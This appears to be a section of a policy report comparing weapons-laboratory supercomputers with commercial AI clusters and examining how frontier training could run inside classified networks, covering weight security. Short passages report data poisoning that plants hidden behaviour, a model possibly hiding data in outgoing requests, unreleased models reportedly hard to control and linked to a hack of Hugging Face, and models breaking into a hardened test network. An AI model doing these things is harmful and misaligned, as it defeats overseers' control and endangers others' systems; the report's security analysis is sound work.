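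It is unclear which models Venado runs now. The plural "models" in the account of the first year does not indicate an upgrade, because NNSA (2025) had already announced "o-series reasoning models" in August 2025. If Venado was still running o3 when GPT-5.6 became available to the government a year later, its newest model was 16 months old.

That release shows how much easier it is to update an unclassified service. Agencies get GPT-5.6 through ChatGPT Enterprise, which is approved by FedRAMP, the federal programme that checks the security of commercial cloud services. OpenAI can update such a service without sending anyone to the customer's building.

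Staff who can use both classified and unclassified systems have a reason to do as much as possible on the unclassified side, where the models are newer. This could tempt them to remove the secrets from a question and ask it there, and a poorly edited question could reveal classified information. Updating the models on the classified side frequently would therefore improve security as well as convenience.

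### Sandia, Livermore and the Genesis Mission

Sandia introduced a chat tool for its employees, SandiaAI Chat, in May 2024, a year before o3 reached Los Alamos. Sandia National Laboratories (2025) describes it as the first such tool at any site in the nuclear weapons complex. Employees can ask it sensitive questions but not classified ones, so they needed a classified machine like Venado for questions about weapon designs.

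Livermore's staff can use Venado too. Their laboratory also provides PyTorch, an AI software library, for El Capitan, so its scientists can train and run their own models on a classified machine, though this does not show how large those models are.

More classified work may come from the Genesis Mission, the national programme for AI in science. Seven of its first 26 challenges concern nuclear weapons and national security (Scoles, 2026, *Genesis is sold as AI for science*). One would use AI to search the Department of Energy's old records, including results from classified experiments and weapons tests. Others would combine data from sensors, simulations and intelligence to detect a nuclear attack, trace radioactive material to its source, or look for signs of smuggling in satellite images. Herbert Lin of Stanford University described AI to Scoles as "just another way of doing computers"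 and said nobody was proposing to let it launch weapons.

The archive project could be especially useful to the weapons laboratories, because they can't repeat the old tests and many of the people who conducted them have retired. It would also make the need-to-know rule harder to maintain, since the search is meant to find connections between records that different groups have kept apart.

The size of the Genesis Mission is a poor guide to how much AI work is classified. As of July 2026, Los Alamos and Sandia were to lead 13 projects under the mission, which *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission* (Horwath, 2026) described as a $5 billion effort. The subjects include fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals, and scientists can study much of this on unclassified machines. But NNSA plans to run its first Genesis projects on its classified Amazon cloud.

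### Running models and training them

Los Alamos uses o3 for inference, not training. Aric Hagberg, who leads computational sciences there, told Vox that for the first time on a really big scale the laboratory was "not in a leadership role".

Inference needs far less hardware than training. OpenAI has not published the size of o3, but the weights of a model with a trillion parameters of 2 bytes each would fit on 21 Grace Hopper chips, each with 96 gigabytes of fast graphics memory. With 32 chips per copy, to leave room for users' conversations, Venado could run 80 copies at once.

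Suppose Los Alamos wanted to train a model with 4 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly what Meta reported for its largest Llama model in 2024. If each of Venado's 2,560 chips sustained 400 trillion operations a second, together they would perform about 10¹⁸ operations a second. The run would occupy the whole machine for about 450 days.

The training that Los Alamos has described on Venado was much smaller and took place during the machine's open year. One team trained models that predict how materials break. The largest had 3 billion parameters and covered five materials: steel, tungsten, aluminium, shale and a plastic-bonded explosive. Most earlier scientific models had fewer than a million parameters and needed retraining for each material. But the team found that models with only millions of parameters sometimes worked well on several materials.

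Another group trained models of the forces between atoms. The group used Venado to run tens of thousands of quantum calculations a day for training data, and could create a new model within 24 hours, LANL reports. Without Venado, the calculations for each model would have taken weeks.

Similar training may now be happening on classified machines. Vox writes that the records of more than 1,000 nuclear tests have become training data for AI, but does not describe the models. If the laboratory retrained o3 on those records, the new weights could contain weapon secrets, and OpenAI could not take them back to its own computers. Small models built for one purpose would avoid that problem, because the laboratory would own them from the start.

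The largest models planned for Mission in 2028 would have more than 500 billion parameters, over 160 times as many as the fracture model.

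## El Capitan compared with AI training clusters in size, cost and speed of construction

El Capitan could train a model on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, in about two weeks. Training one of the largest models of 2026 would probably take it one to three years. The largest AI site is now more than 30 times as fast as El Capitan at training. The owners of the three largest sites put their first computers there into service within about 16 months of clearing the land.

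### El Capitan's place on the TOP500

The TOP500 ranks the world's fastest supercomputers every June and November. El Capitan held first place until June 2026, when LineShine, a new machine in Shenzhen, overtook it. In November 2026 El Capitan was still second, with 1.809 exaflops to LineShine's 2.198 (Ma, 2026, *China’s LineShine retains top world supercomputer ranking, leads two global benchmarks*).

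The list ranks machines by LINPACK, a test in which a computer solves a very large set of linear equations with 64-bit numbers. A LINPACK score is a reasonable guide to performance in weapons simulation but not in AI training, because chip designers have sped up the 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic used in training far more than 64-bit arithmetic.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) compares Microsoft's Eagle, which uses graphics processors, with Japan's Fugaku, which has none. Eagle is only about 27% faster on LINPACK but almost seven times as fast at 8-bit precision. China's LineShine has no graphics processors either, so its LINPACK lead over El Capitan is not evidence that it could train a model faster. Experts quoted by The Express Tribune (2026) thought the result might reveal more about China's wish to show self-sufficiency than about its position in AI.

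The most recent AI chips are even less suited to the 64-bit arithmetic that LINPACK measures. NVIDIA's B200 can do about 40 trillion 64-bit operations a second, but its successor, the B300, can do little more than 1 trillion, because NVIDIA used the space on the chip for low-precision arithmetic. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, has about nine times as many chips as El Capitan, three-quarters of them B300s, but its theoretical 64-bit speed is only about 1.6 times as high.

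Most AI clusters are missing from the TOP500 list. Entry is voluntary, and running LINPACK takes a cluster away from paying work. Companies may also not want competitors to know the size of their largest machines. Eagle is an exception, and ranked seventh in June 2026, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). Chinese owners stopped submitting new machines in 2022, presumably to avoid scrutiny and US sanctions, and LineShine was China's first new entry in three years.

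TOP500 (2026) announced that the top ten did not change between June and November and that only 27 of the 500 machines were new, the fewest ever. Spending on computers was booming at the time. *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026) reports that the list's organisers concluded that growth had moved to "AI factories".

### The machines side by side

The best public figures for AI clusters come from Epoch AI, a research group that studies satellite images, building permits and company statements. It often expresses a site's speed in H100 equivalents, the number of NVIDIA H100 chips that would match its peak speed. The H100 was the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Each of El Capitan's processors is about as fast as one H100 at 16-bit precision, so the whole machine is equivalent to about 44,000 H100s.

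According to Epoch AI, the three largest AI sites at the end of November 2026 were Colossus 2 in Memphis (1,475,000 H100 equivalents), Stargate Abilene (1,019,000) and New Carlisle in Indiana (818,000). Meta's Prometheus in Ohio and Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta had about 770,000 each.

| | Sierra | El Capitan | Colossus 2 | Stargate Abilene | New Carlisle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the chips | US government | US government | SpaceXAI | Oracle | Amazon |
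| Main users | Weapons laboratories | Weapons laboratories | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| AI chips | 17,280 | 44,544 | About 580,000 | About 403,000 | More than 1 million |
| Peak speed, 64-bit | 0.125 exaflops | 2.79 exaflops | About 5 exaflops | About 4.4 exaflops | None published |
| Peak speed, 16-bit | 2.2 exaflops | 44 exaflops | 1,460 exaflops | 1,010 exaflops | 810 exaflops |
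| Peak speed, 8-bit | No gain over 16-bit | 87 exaflops | 2,920 exaflops | 2,020 exaflops | 1,620 exaflops |
| Fast memory on the chips | 0.28 petabytes | 5.7 petabytes | About 150 petabytes | About 105 petabytes | More than 100 petabytes |
| Power for computing | 11 megawatts supplied | 36 megawatts at most | 1,246 megawatts | 824 megawatts | 1,037 megawatts |
| Cost | About $125 million | $600 million | About $47 billion | $31 billion | $39 billion |
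| Time to first regular use | About 4 years from contract | About 6 years from contract | 8 months from land clearing | 16 months from land clearing | 16 months from land clearing |

The figures for the AI sites are estimates, but company statements support some of them. SpaceX's stock market filing, quoted in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, describes two clusters of 110,000 processors each and an expansion of at least 220,000, for a total of at least 440,000 by June 2026. Epoch's higher November estimate implies about 580,000. Oracle told investors in September that it had delivered six of Abilene's eight buildings, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. Epoch estimates that the other two started work around November 1. The head of Amazon's cloud business said in October 2025 that about 500,000 of its Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana. The site's speed has since grown by a factor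 of 2.7, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*.

When a company has not disclosed its chips, Epoch often estimates power from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images. Its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. The order of the three sites is therefore uncertain, but El Capitan is so much smaller that an error of this size would barely affect the comparison.

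More importantly, El Capitan is one computer, and its network lets a single job use every node. An AI site can consist of many buildings, and its owner may divide it among several customers and between training and inference. The totals for Colossus 2 and the other sites are therefore upper limits on what one training run there could use.

### Power and cost for the same work

At 16-bit precision, Abilene is about 23 times as fast as El Capitan and needs about 23 times the power. Colossus 2 does slightly less computation per megawatt than El Capitan, and New Carlisle does about a third less. The AI companies lead because they bought more chips and electricity, and a weapons laboratory could match them if it had enough of both, using hardware it already knows how to run.

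Electricity would be the harder of the two to find at Livermore. Each of Abilene's eight buildings needs 103 megawatts for its computers alone, but Building 453 has only 85 megawatts in total.

El Capitan also cost less for its speed, at about $14 million per exaflop of 16-bit speed compared with about $31 million at Abilene. Part of the difference is that Epoch's figures appear to cover buildings and power equipment as well as computers, while El Capitan's $600 million leaves out the upgrade of Building 453. Including that upgrade, which cost just under $100 million, would raise El Capitan's cost only to about $16 million per exaflop.

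Two other explanations seem more important. Pilz and colleagues note that public projects often get larger discounts on hardware than companies do. Livermore also agreed on El Capitan's price in 2019, before the AI boom pushed up demand for the kind of chips it uses. A government that ordered a large cluster today would probably pay much more than Livermore did.

Epoch's cost figures are rough. They come to almost exactly $38 billion per gigawatt for each of these sites, so they seem to be power estimates multiplied by a standard price. The $47 billion for Colossus 2 is its latest power figure multiplied by the same rate. Sierra's $125 million is also approximate. It is the difference between the combined cost of Summit and Sierra, at least $325 million, and Pilz and colleagues' estimate for Summit, about $200 million in 2025 dollars.

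### How long a training run would take

The time needed to train a model depends on four numbers:

training time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × peak speed of each chip × fraction achieved)

El Capitan has 44,544 processors. Pilz and colleagues put its 16-bit speed at 22% of Colossus's, the first large cluster built by Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI). Colossus had a peak speed of 1.98 × 10²⁰ operations a second in March 2025, so El Capitan's is about 4.4 × 10¹⁹, or 9.8 × 10¹⁴ per processor.

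No computer reaches its peak speed in training, because processors spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Pilz and colleagues assume that training runs achieve 40% of the peak. A figure of 35% allows for some extra difficulty on El Capitan, which was not designed mainly for AI. As a rough check, El Capitan has scored 16.7 exaflops, or 38% of its 16-bit peak, on HPL-MxP, a version of LINPACK that runs mostly at low precision. Training a model is a different calculation, so the real figure could easily be lower.

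At 35% utilization, El Capitan performs about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ useful operations a second, or about 1.3 × 10²⁴ a day.

OpenAI has never published the number of operations it used to train GPT-4, but a widely used outside estimate is 2 × 10²⁵. El Capitan would need 15 days to perform that many, or 26 days if it achieved only 20% of its peak speed. Even 26 days is less than 2% of a five-year working life. Meta's largest Llama model of 2024 would take about 30 days to train on El Capitan, compared with about 450 on Venado.

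For 2026 models, the leading companies don't publish training totals either, so there are two indirect ways to estimate them:

- **From the trend.** The largest training runs grew by a factor of 4.2 a year between 2018 and 2024, according to research cited by Pilz and colleagues. Three more years of that growth from GPT-4 would give 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations.
- **From the clusters.** Pilz and colleagues found that the largest company cluster usually had about ten times the speed that the largest training run required. In March 2026 the largest site had about 690,000 H100 equivalents. A tenth of that, running for 100 days at 40% of its peak, would perform about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

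| Training run | Operations | Sierra | El Capitan | Colossus 2, whole site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 10 months | 15 days | 11 hours |
| Largest Llama model, 2024 | 4 × 10²⁵ | 20 months | 30 days | 22 hours |
| Large 2026 model, lower estimate | 5 × 10²⁶ | 21 years | 1 year | 11 days |
| Large 2026 model, higher estimate | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 63 years | 3 years | 5 weeks |

The times in the table assume 16-bit arithmetic and 35% of peak speed. Using 8-bit numbers for most of the work could cut the times for El Capitan and Colossus 2 by up to half. The table also leaves out the developer's earlier work, including experiments and failed runs, which can take more computing in total than the final training run.

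El Capitan is therefore large enough to train a serious model for the laboratories' own use, but much too small to keep up with the leading companies. Training a model with 500 billion parameters, about the size Los Alamos has in mind for Mission, on 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) would take about 23 days on El Capitan. This estimate uses the common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, which gives a total of 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The weapons programme could probably spare the machine for 23 days if it had a strong reason. Training one of the leading companies' 2026 models would take most of the machine's life, which the programme could not give up.

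### When companies overtook the laboratories

Government laboratories owned the largest known machines for AI until about 2023. Pilz and colleagues collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers and listed the fastest at each date. The table extends their list with later record holders from Epoch AI's data and its November 2026 ranking.

| Date | Fastest known machine or site for AI | Owner | H100 equivalents |
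|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 and June 2020 | Summit | Oak Ridge | 3,500 |
| June 2021 | Sunway OceanLight | Chinese public sector | 6,000 |
| June 2022 and June 2023 | Frontier | Oak Ridge | 14,600 |
| June 2024 | GenAI 2024a | Meta | 24,600 |
| March 2025 | Colossus | xAI | 200,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 470,000 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 |

Summit and Frontier belong to the open science side of the Department of Energy, not the weapons program, although Sierra, a weapons computer with the same processors as Summit, was well over half as fast as Summit. Even when the government laboratories had the biggest machines, companies carried out the vast majority of large AI training runs.

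The changeover may have happened earlier than the table suggests. Pilz and colleagues' data cover only 10% to 20% of the world's AI computing, and governments disclose their machines more readily than companies do. Google in particular publishes little about the chips it makes for itself. Pilz and colleagues were also unsure whether OceanLight's processors should count as AI chips.

El Capitan came close to leading the list. Its nodes were all on site by the end of May 2024, and at full speed it would have been almost twice as fast as the Meta cluster that ranked first in June, but Livermore was still testing it. By the time the laboratory accepted the machine in October, Colossus had been running for a month with 100,000 H100 equivalents, more than twice El Capitan's speed. El Capitan had 22% of the leader's speed in March 2025 and about 3% in November 2026.

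The gap opened because companies increased their spending much faster. Between 2019 and early 2025, the leading company machines became 2.7 times faster each year, while the leading public machines became 1.9 times faster. Companies' share of the AI computing in the data rose from less than 40% to about 80%. By the end of 2025, five American cloud companies controlled about 71% of the world's AI computing, according to an Epoch estimate that 翁 cites.

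AI clusters have since grown even faster than Pilz and colleagues expected. They projected that the leading machine would have 500,000 H100 equivalents in June 2026, but Colossus 2 had about 1.1 million. Epoch finds that the record for the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The next weapons machine, Mission, will not close the gap. Mission and Vision are part of a $370 million investment, about 1% of Abilene's estimated cost.

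### Why the companies build faster

xAI built the original Colossus in 122 days, according to a SemiAnalysis report quoted in OODA Loop's *xAI’s Colossus 2*. For Colossus 2 it began clearing land beside an existing building in February 2025, and the first 110,000 processors were running by October. The whole Abilene site took about 29 months. El Capitan took 73 months from contract to regular production, although it has only about a ninth as many chips as Abilene.

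These figures exaggerate the difference, because they start at different points. By the time a company clears land, it has already chosen the site, designed the buildings and usually ordered the chips. Livermore signed its contract when nobody had designed El Capitan's processor. The 73 months divide up as follows:

| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the machine and waiting for the processors | August 2019 – March 2024 | 55 months |
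| Installation and acceptance tests | March – October 2024 | 7 months |
| Further unclassified use | October 2024 – March 2025 | 5 months |
| Move to the classified network and preparation for production | March – September 2025 | 6 months |

The laboratory and its vendor installed El Capitan's hardware at close to a commercial pace. Its 44,544 processors arrived within about three months. At Abilene, Oracle began delivering racks in June 2025, and Epoch thinks the first building had about 50,000 chips in operation by late September. El Capitan was a single installation, while Oracle went on to repeat the process in more buildings.

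Most of El Capitan's delay came from ordering a processor that did not yet exist. A laboratory could avoid much of that delay by buying chips already in production, as it does for its commodity clusters. It would lose the chance to influence the chip's design, but that influence matters less for AI training than for weapons codes because chip companies already design for AI customers.

The companies also take shortcuts with buildings and power. xAI put gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get approval sooner. Amazon cools New Carlisle with outside air and needs no separate cooling plant. Meta assembled Prometheus from ordinary data centres, rented space and weatherproof tents, according to Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*. A classified site could use the turbines and perhaps the air cooling if they met its security rules. Tents and rented space would be much harder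 to fit inside a guarded perimeter.

Isolation directly causes a fairly short delay, at most the six months of the last stage in the table. But the size of the world's largest cluster doubles every seven months, so a cluster that matched the largest on the day it was ready would be only about 55% as large as the new leader by the time it began classified work.

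## What AI training would need inside a classified network

Isolation would barely affect the main training run of a large model, because the chips exchange data almost entirely with each other. The work before and after the run would be much harder to isolate. Researchers change their code every day, some kinds of training use live websites, and a company normally wants to sell the model to customers on the internet. The weapons laboratories have ways to deal with daily code changes, but not with the other two.

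### How a weapons simulation runs

A leading weapons machine runs jobs from many users. In each job, the code gives every processor a block of the weapon's cells and repeats the same cycle:

1. Each processor calculates how conditions such as pressure and temperature change in its own cells during one time step.
2. Processors with adjoining blocks exchange the values along their shared faces.
3. All the processors agree on the length of the next time step, which takes only one number from each.
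4. Every so often, the code saves results for the user to view, along with a checkpoint, a copy of its state from which it can restart after a failure.

Most data moves between neighbouring processors. If each processor holds a block of 100 × 100 × 100 cells, only about 6% of them lie on the surface, so it shares a small part of its data at each step. Some physical effects, such as radiation, travel further and need more communication.

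### How a training run works

A large language model is too big for one chip, so a group of chips holds each copy, and many groups train together:

1. Each group takes a different batch of text from storage and predicts each token from the ones before it.
2. The group compares its predictions with the real text and calculates a gradient, a set of numbers that shows how to change each weight to reduce the error.
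3. All the groups average their gradients over the network.
4. Every group changes its weights by the same amounts, and they all start the next step together.

No group can continue until the average is ready, so one slow chip can hold up the whole cluster. *Mycroft* (2025), a paper on diagnosing such delays, describes chips exchanging gigabytes within hundreds of milliseconds. A model with a trillion parameters has 2 terabytes of gradients at 2 bytes each. If each copy of the model is split across 1,000 chips, each chip must exchange at least 2 gigabytes at every step.

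A classified site can use the same internal network as any other site, so isolation does not slow this exchange within a site. The exchange would be slower between sites, because the weapons laboratories' 100-gigabit-per-second line would take 160 seconds to send 2 terabytes once, while a training step usually takes seconds.

| | Weapons simulation | Frontier training |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Many jobs from many users | One job can fill a cluster for months |
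| Communication | Mostly between neighbouring blocks | Among all the groups at every step |
| Code | Used and improved for decades | Changes constantly between runs |
| Input | A description of the device, plus tables of material properties | Tens of terabytes of text, and more with images and video |
| Result | Read by a few cleared people | A model that the company wants to use or sell |

### Checkpoints and failures

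A training checkpoint contains the model's weights and extra numbers that the training method keeps for each weight. It commonly takes about 12 bytes per parameter, or 12 terabytes for a trillion-parameter model. All the checkpoints can stay inside the site, but each one contains the whole model. The research organisation RAND warns in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that leftover checkpoints may be less well guarded than the main copy.

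Clusters need frequent checkpoints because they fail often. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips and had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days, about one every three hours, according to *MoFa* (2025). At the same failure rate per chip, a run on all 403,000 chips at Stargate Abilene would have a failure every seven or eight minutes.

After a failure, the software isolates the faulty part, loads the last checkpoint and repeats the work done since then. With a failure every three hours, hourly checkpoints would waste about a sixth of the run, and checkpoints every ten minutes about 3%. Saving checkpoints more often also takes more time, however. For its PaLM model, Google took a snapshot in memory every ten minutes and saved the full set of parameters less often, according to *GoCkpt* (2025).

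Most of these failures would be no harder to fix on a classified network. *GoCkpt* cites Alibaba figures showing that a restart could fix 73% of them. The rest would be harder. *Mycroft* describes cases in which one operation gets stuck without raising an alarm, and the chips sit idle until somebody notices. An engineer can deal with this from home on an ordinary cluster, but a classified network would need cleared engineers on site day and night.

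Some faults also take several organisations to diagnose. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a 504-chip cluster, traced a storage bottleneck that appeared only in full-scale use. The organisations could identify it because they shared monitoring data. At a classified site, the chip maker and the storage supplier would both need cleared staff to do the same.

### What crosses the boundary at each stage

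The amounts below are rough estimates for a trillion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens.

| Stage | What has to cross | How much and how often | Fit with the laboratories' methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Text, images and video come in | About 40 terabytes of text before each large run; petabytes with video | Good, with larger links or hand-carried drives |
| Experiments | Code and libraries come in; results go out if researchers work outside | Small files, many times a day | Good only if the researchers work inside |
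| Main run | Corrections to the software come in | A few files a week | Good |
| Reinforcement learning with live tools | Requests go out and replies come in | Possibly millions of each | Poor |
| Evaluation | Tests come in and scores go out | Usually megabytes, for each version | Good for company staff, poor for outsiders |
| Release | The weights go out | 2 terabytes for each release | Poor |

Livermore's tape service could bring in 40 terabytes of text in 14 loads of up to four hours each, which would take a little over two days. A petabyte of video would take about eight weeks, so a company would do better to carry it in on drives.

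Checking the data is harder than moving it. An attacker could plant text on public websites that teaches the model a hidden behaviour, and 40 terabytes is about 13 billion pages, too many for people to check. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the most secure AI sites, would keep all outside data in a separate area until software had screened it, but it states that no current method reliably stops a sophisticated attacker. The weapons laboratories have the same weakness with imported software, but an AI developer imports far more material.

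During the experimental stage, researchers repeatedly test ideas on smaller models, study the results and change the code. Suppose 200 researchers worked outside and each wanted to take out five results a day. If two reviewers each spent 15 minutes on every result, the reviews would take 500 hours a day and require more than 60 full-time staff. The researchers would therefore have to work inside, at terminals like those the weapons scientists use.

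AI developers could still write routine engineering code on unclassified machines, as weapons programmers do. But developing a valuable new training method there would expose the method, which is the secret they need to protect.

The main training run suits a classified network best. The developer can bring in the data and software beforehand and keep the same versions for most of the run, so weekly updates to AI libraries matter much less. Staff can monitor progress from inside the network, so nothing has to leave it.

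The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Mathematics problems and programming tasks with automatic tests can run entirely inside the network, but tasks on live websites require the model to send requests out, which an inbound one-way link can't carry.

Suppose a training run includes a million attempts at tasks, with 20 web requests each. At a kilobyte per request, the requests would total only 20 gigabytes, but people could not review all 20 million, and a model could hide data in them. The developer could instead copy websites, documentation and software packages onto the classified network. The copies would go out of date and could not fully reproduce a live service or other people's reactions.

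Working with copies would also prevent some accidents. Mills (2026) reports in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that unreleased models caused some of the industry's worst safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. A model with no outside connection could not have attacked the site. So although isolation would hinder this kind of training, it would also make it considerably safer.

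Company staff can evaluate a finished model inside the site, but outside testers often get very little time. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's model from November 10 to 13, 2026. OpenAI launched the model within about a week. At a classified site, the testers would have needed to get clearances well in advance and to bring in their simulated network.

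To release a model in the usual way, the company has to copy the weights to servers that customers reach over the internet, and a thief can attack those servers. Training in isolation would still protect the model while it was furthest ahead of its competitors, but the protection would end at release.

If the company kept the weights inside the network and let only the answers out, a service giving a billion answers a day, at 2 kilobytes each, would send out 2 terabytes a day, the size of the model. A limit on outgoing data high enough to allow that traffic could not stop a thief from sending out the weights.

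### RAND's security levels

RAND's 2024 report describes five levels of security for model weights. Each includes all the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Examples of what RAND recommends |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Encrypt the weights, require multifactor login, and normally install software updates within two weeks |
| SL2 | Keep weights on servers only, and record every sensitive interaction with them |
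| SL3 | Screen staff with access every six months, and hire skilled attackers to test the defences with real employee logins |
| SL4 | Keep weights in a physically separate system whose hardware limits the rate of outgoing data, with four independent layers of defence |
| SL5 | Keep every copy in extreme isolation, for instance on a network that lets out at most 50 gigabytes a month |

RAND suggests limiting the data that leaves each year at SL4 to about 5% of the size of the weights, though it wants more research on the exact figure. For a 2-terabyte model, that is 100 gigabytes a year, or an average of 25 kilobits a second, slower than a late-1990s dial-up modem. A thief who used the entire allowance would need 20 years to copy out the whole model. The same allowance would cover about 137,000 short answers a day, plenty for a company's own staff but far too few for the public.

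RAND's monthly limit at SL5 also counts drives and paper that people carry out, and several people have to approve each removal. RAND makes an exception for extracting the weights.

### The draft standard for Level 5

Thiergart and colleagues belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that began work in March 2025 with security staff from AI companies, former officials and data centre operators. The group wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* justifies the project on the grounds that a safe future depends on strong security and on containing frontier AI development.

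The group plans for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Its main example of a target is a company close to automating AI research. Such a company would earn more of its money by using its model internally to make discoveries and build better models, and less by selling access. If that is right, the difficulty with release matters much less, because the most valuable model would not have to be released.

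The draft describes a large isolated network for research, with smaller "weight enclaves" inside it. Anything that needs direct access to the weights, including training, happens in an enclave. Only tested and digitally signed code can run there, and nobody can write code interactively. Researchers and AI models can try out new code in confined environments on the larger network.

Each enclave occupies a single site, and its hardware limits how fast data can leave. Larger transfers have to go on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that these limits might make training across several sites impossible. They speculate that sites doing reinforcement learning could instead exchange drives once a day.

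The draft calls the larger network air-gapped, but encrypted lines can link its sites, as they do at the weapons laboratories. Each line would have two encryptors in a row, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one would not expose the data.

The enclaves would be stricter in some ways than the weapons laboratories, where scientists can write and run their own programs on El Capitan and very large files can leave Livermore over its classified line. Livermore has experts read exports to the unclassified side, while an enclave would rely mainly on limiting how much data can leave. That limit works even if nobody notices the theft, but it doesn't protect secrets short enough to fit within it.

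Some of an AI company's most valuable secrets can be stated briefly. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that training methods exist in code, documents and people's heads, and that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them. To protect these secrets, a company would need something like the laboratories' classification guides and need-to-know rules.

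The chips also need better security. Thiergart and colleagues want AI processors that protect the weights even if an attacker controls the computer around them. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still rely on the computer's main processor for part of this protection, and vendors don't promise that such features withstand physical attack. New hardware features take years to develop, so a company would have to press chip makers for them well before it bought the cluster, as the weapons laboratories do when they want changes to a processor.

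### Who would secure the site

Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough to stop a determined foreign government. The US government could help by investigating employees for clearances and providing encryptors certified by the National Security Agency. It might also give the company access to its programme for trusted chip manufacturing.

A company could run its own site with this kind of help, or the government could own the site and hire a company to operate it, as it does at the weapons laboratories. A company with its own site could keep control of its model and its customers. At a government site, the company would need a federal official's approval for each machine and would have to accept outside inspections. The government would gain much more power over the model's use, which some advocates would welcome and many companies would resist.

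Current US policy is closer to helping companies secure their own sites. President Trump's AI Action Plan called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) explains that NIST's draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) responds to that call and draws on supercomputer security. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) argues that frontier training sites need separate treatment because they put so much value in one place and will attract foreign governments and dishonest insiders.

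Isolation alone would not keep such attackers out. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists attack methods that include breaking into air-gapped networks and picking up signals that leak from equipment. Thiergart and colleagues therefore propose shielding the walls and banning wireless devices, which is much easier in a new building than in an old one.

### Speed, talent and scrutiny

Companies worry most about speed. Their security teams want better protection but try not to slow development, according to *Securing AI from exfiltration*. Under RAND's SL4, the security team could instead veto even commercially important decisions. RAND also expects popular AI software to fail a strict security review because it depends on so many other packages. The company would have to secure all of them or write its own replacement.

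If only one company isolated its training, it could fall behind its competitors. To avoid this, the SL5 Task Force proposes preparing the buildings and hardware now and accepting the slower work only when the threat justifies it. This seems sensible, but companies still have much to do. *Security*, a talk from May 2025, mentions that some developers still kept model weights on researchers' laptops.

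Staffing could be a bigger obstacle than equipment. A Q clearance normally requires US citizenship, and AI companies employ many researchers from abroad. The draft standard has its own five tiers of vetting, so a company could in principle admit foreign researchers. Those with the most access would still have to accept intensive monitoring and restrictions after they left. Only people in the highest tier could enter the secure areas without an escort, and at least two of them would have to be present.

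A company could probably keep most of its researchers if private vetting is good enough, but it might lose some of its best ones if they need government clearances. If AI systems did more of the research, fewer people would need access, but the company would have to trust those systems.

Isolation also makes it harder for outsiders to check a model. *Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone*, a post on LessWrong, argues that auditors need access to the weights because they miss too much when they can only send questions and read the answers. But giving auditors a copy risks a leak. They could instead work at the developer's site in a SCIF, a secure room for handling intelligence. The developer would still control who came in and what they could publish, unless a law or contract gave the auditors their own rights.

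### Keeping the strongest models inside

In November 2026, Mills reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to stop releasing their most advanced models and use them only internally. More than two dozen people familiar with the discussions described models that were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some employees thought the companies should stop training new models.

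This strengthens the case for isolated training, because a model that stays inside never has to pass the release stage. Its results can still be valuable. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and a proof is a small text file that reviewers can read before it leaves the network.

A company might also sell limited access to such a model through scientific or business products, an option Mills describes. That would restore a connection to customers, and the company could safely release only a small volume of answers.

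An internal model is not isolated if thousands of employees can reach it over an ordinary company network, and a thief may be able to reach it too. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed the first stage of a recent model's training to improve security. Mills does not report how long the delay lasted.

Internal use would also make the scrutiny problem worse, because the customers and independent researchers who find faults in released models could not examine a model that only its developer could use.

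### Models that break into networks

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, a hardened test network, in every completed run without human help. Unlike earlier test networks, Zero Energy had no deliberate weakness for models to find. The institute spent five months building it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

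The result weakens the argument that a company can adequately protect its weights on a well-defended network connected to the internet. The SL5 Task Force planned for attackers with up to $1 billion, and a model can now do part of their work for a few hundred dollars. An isolated network at least denies a remote attacker an easy place to start.

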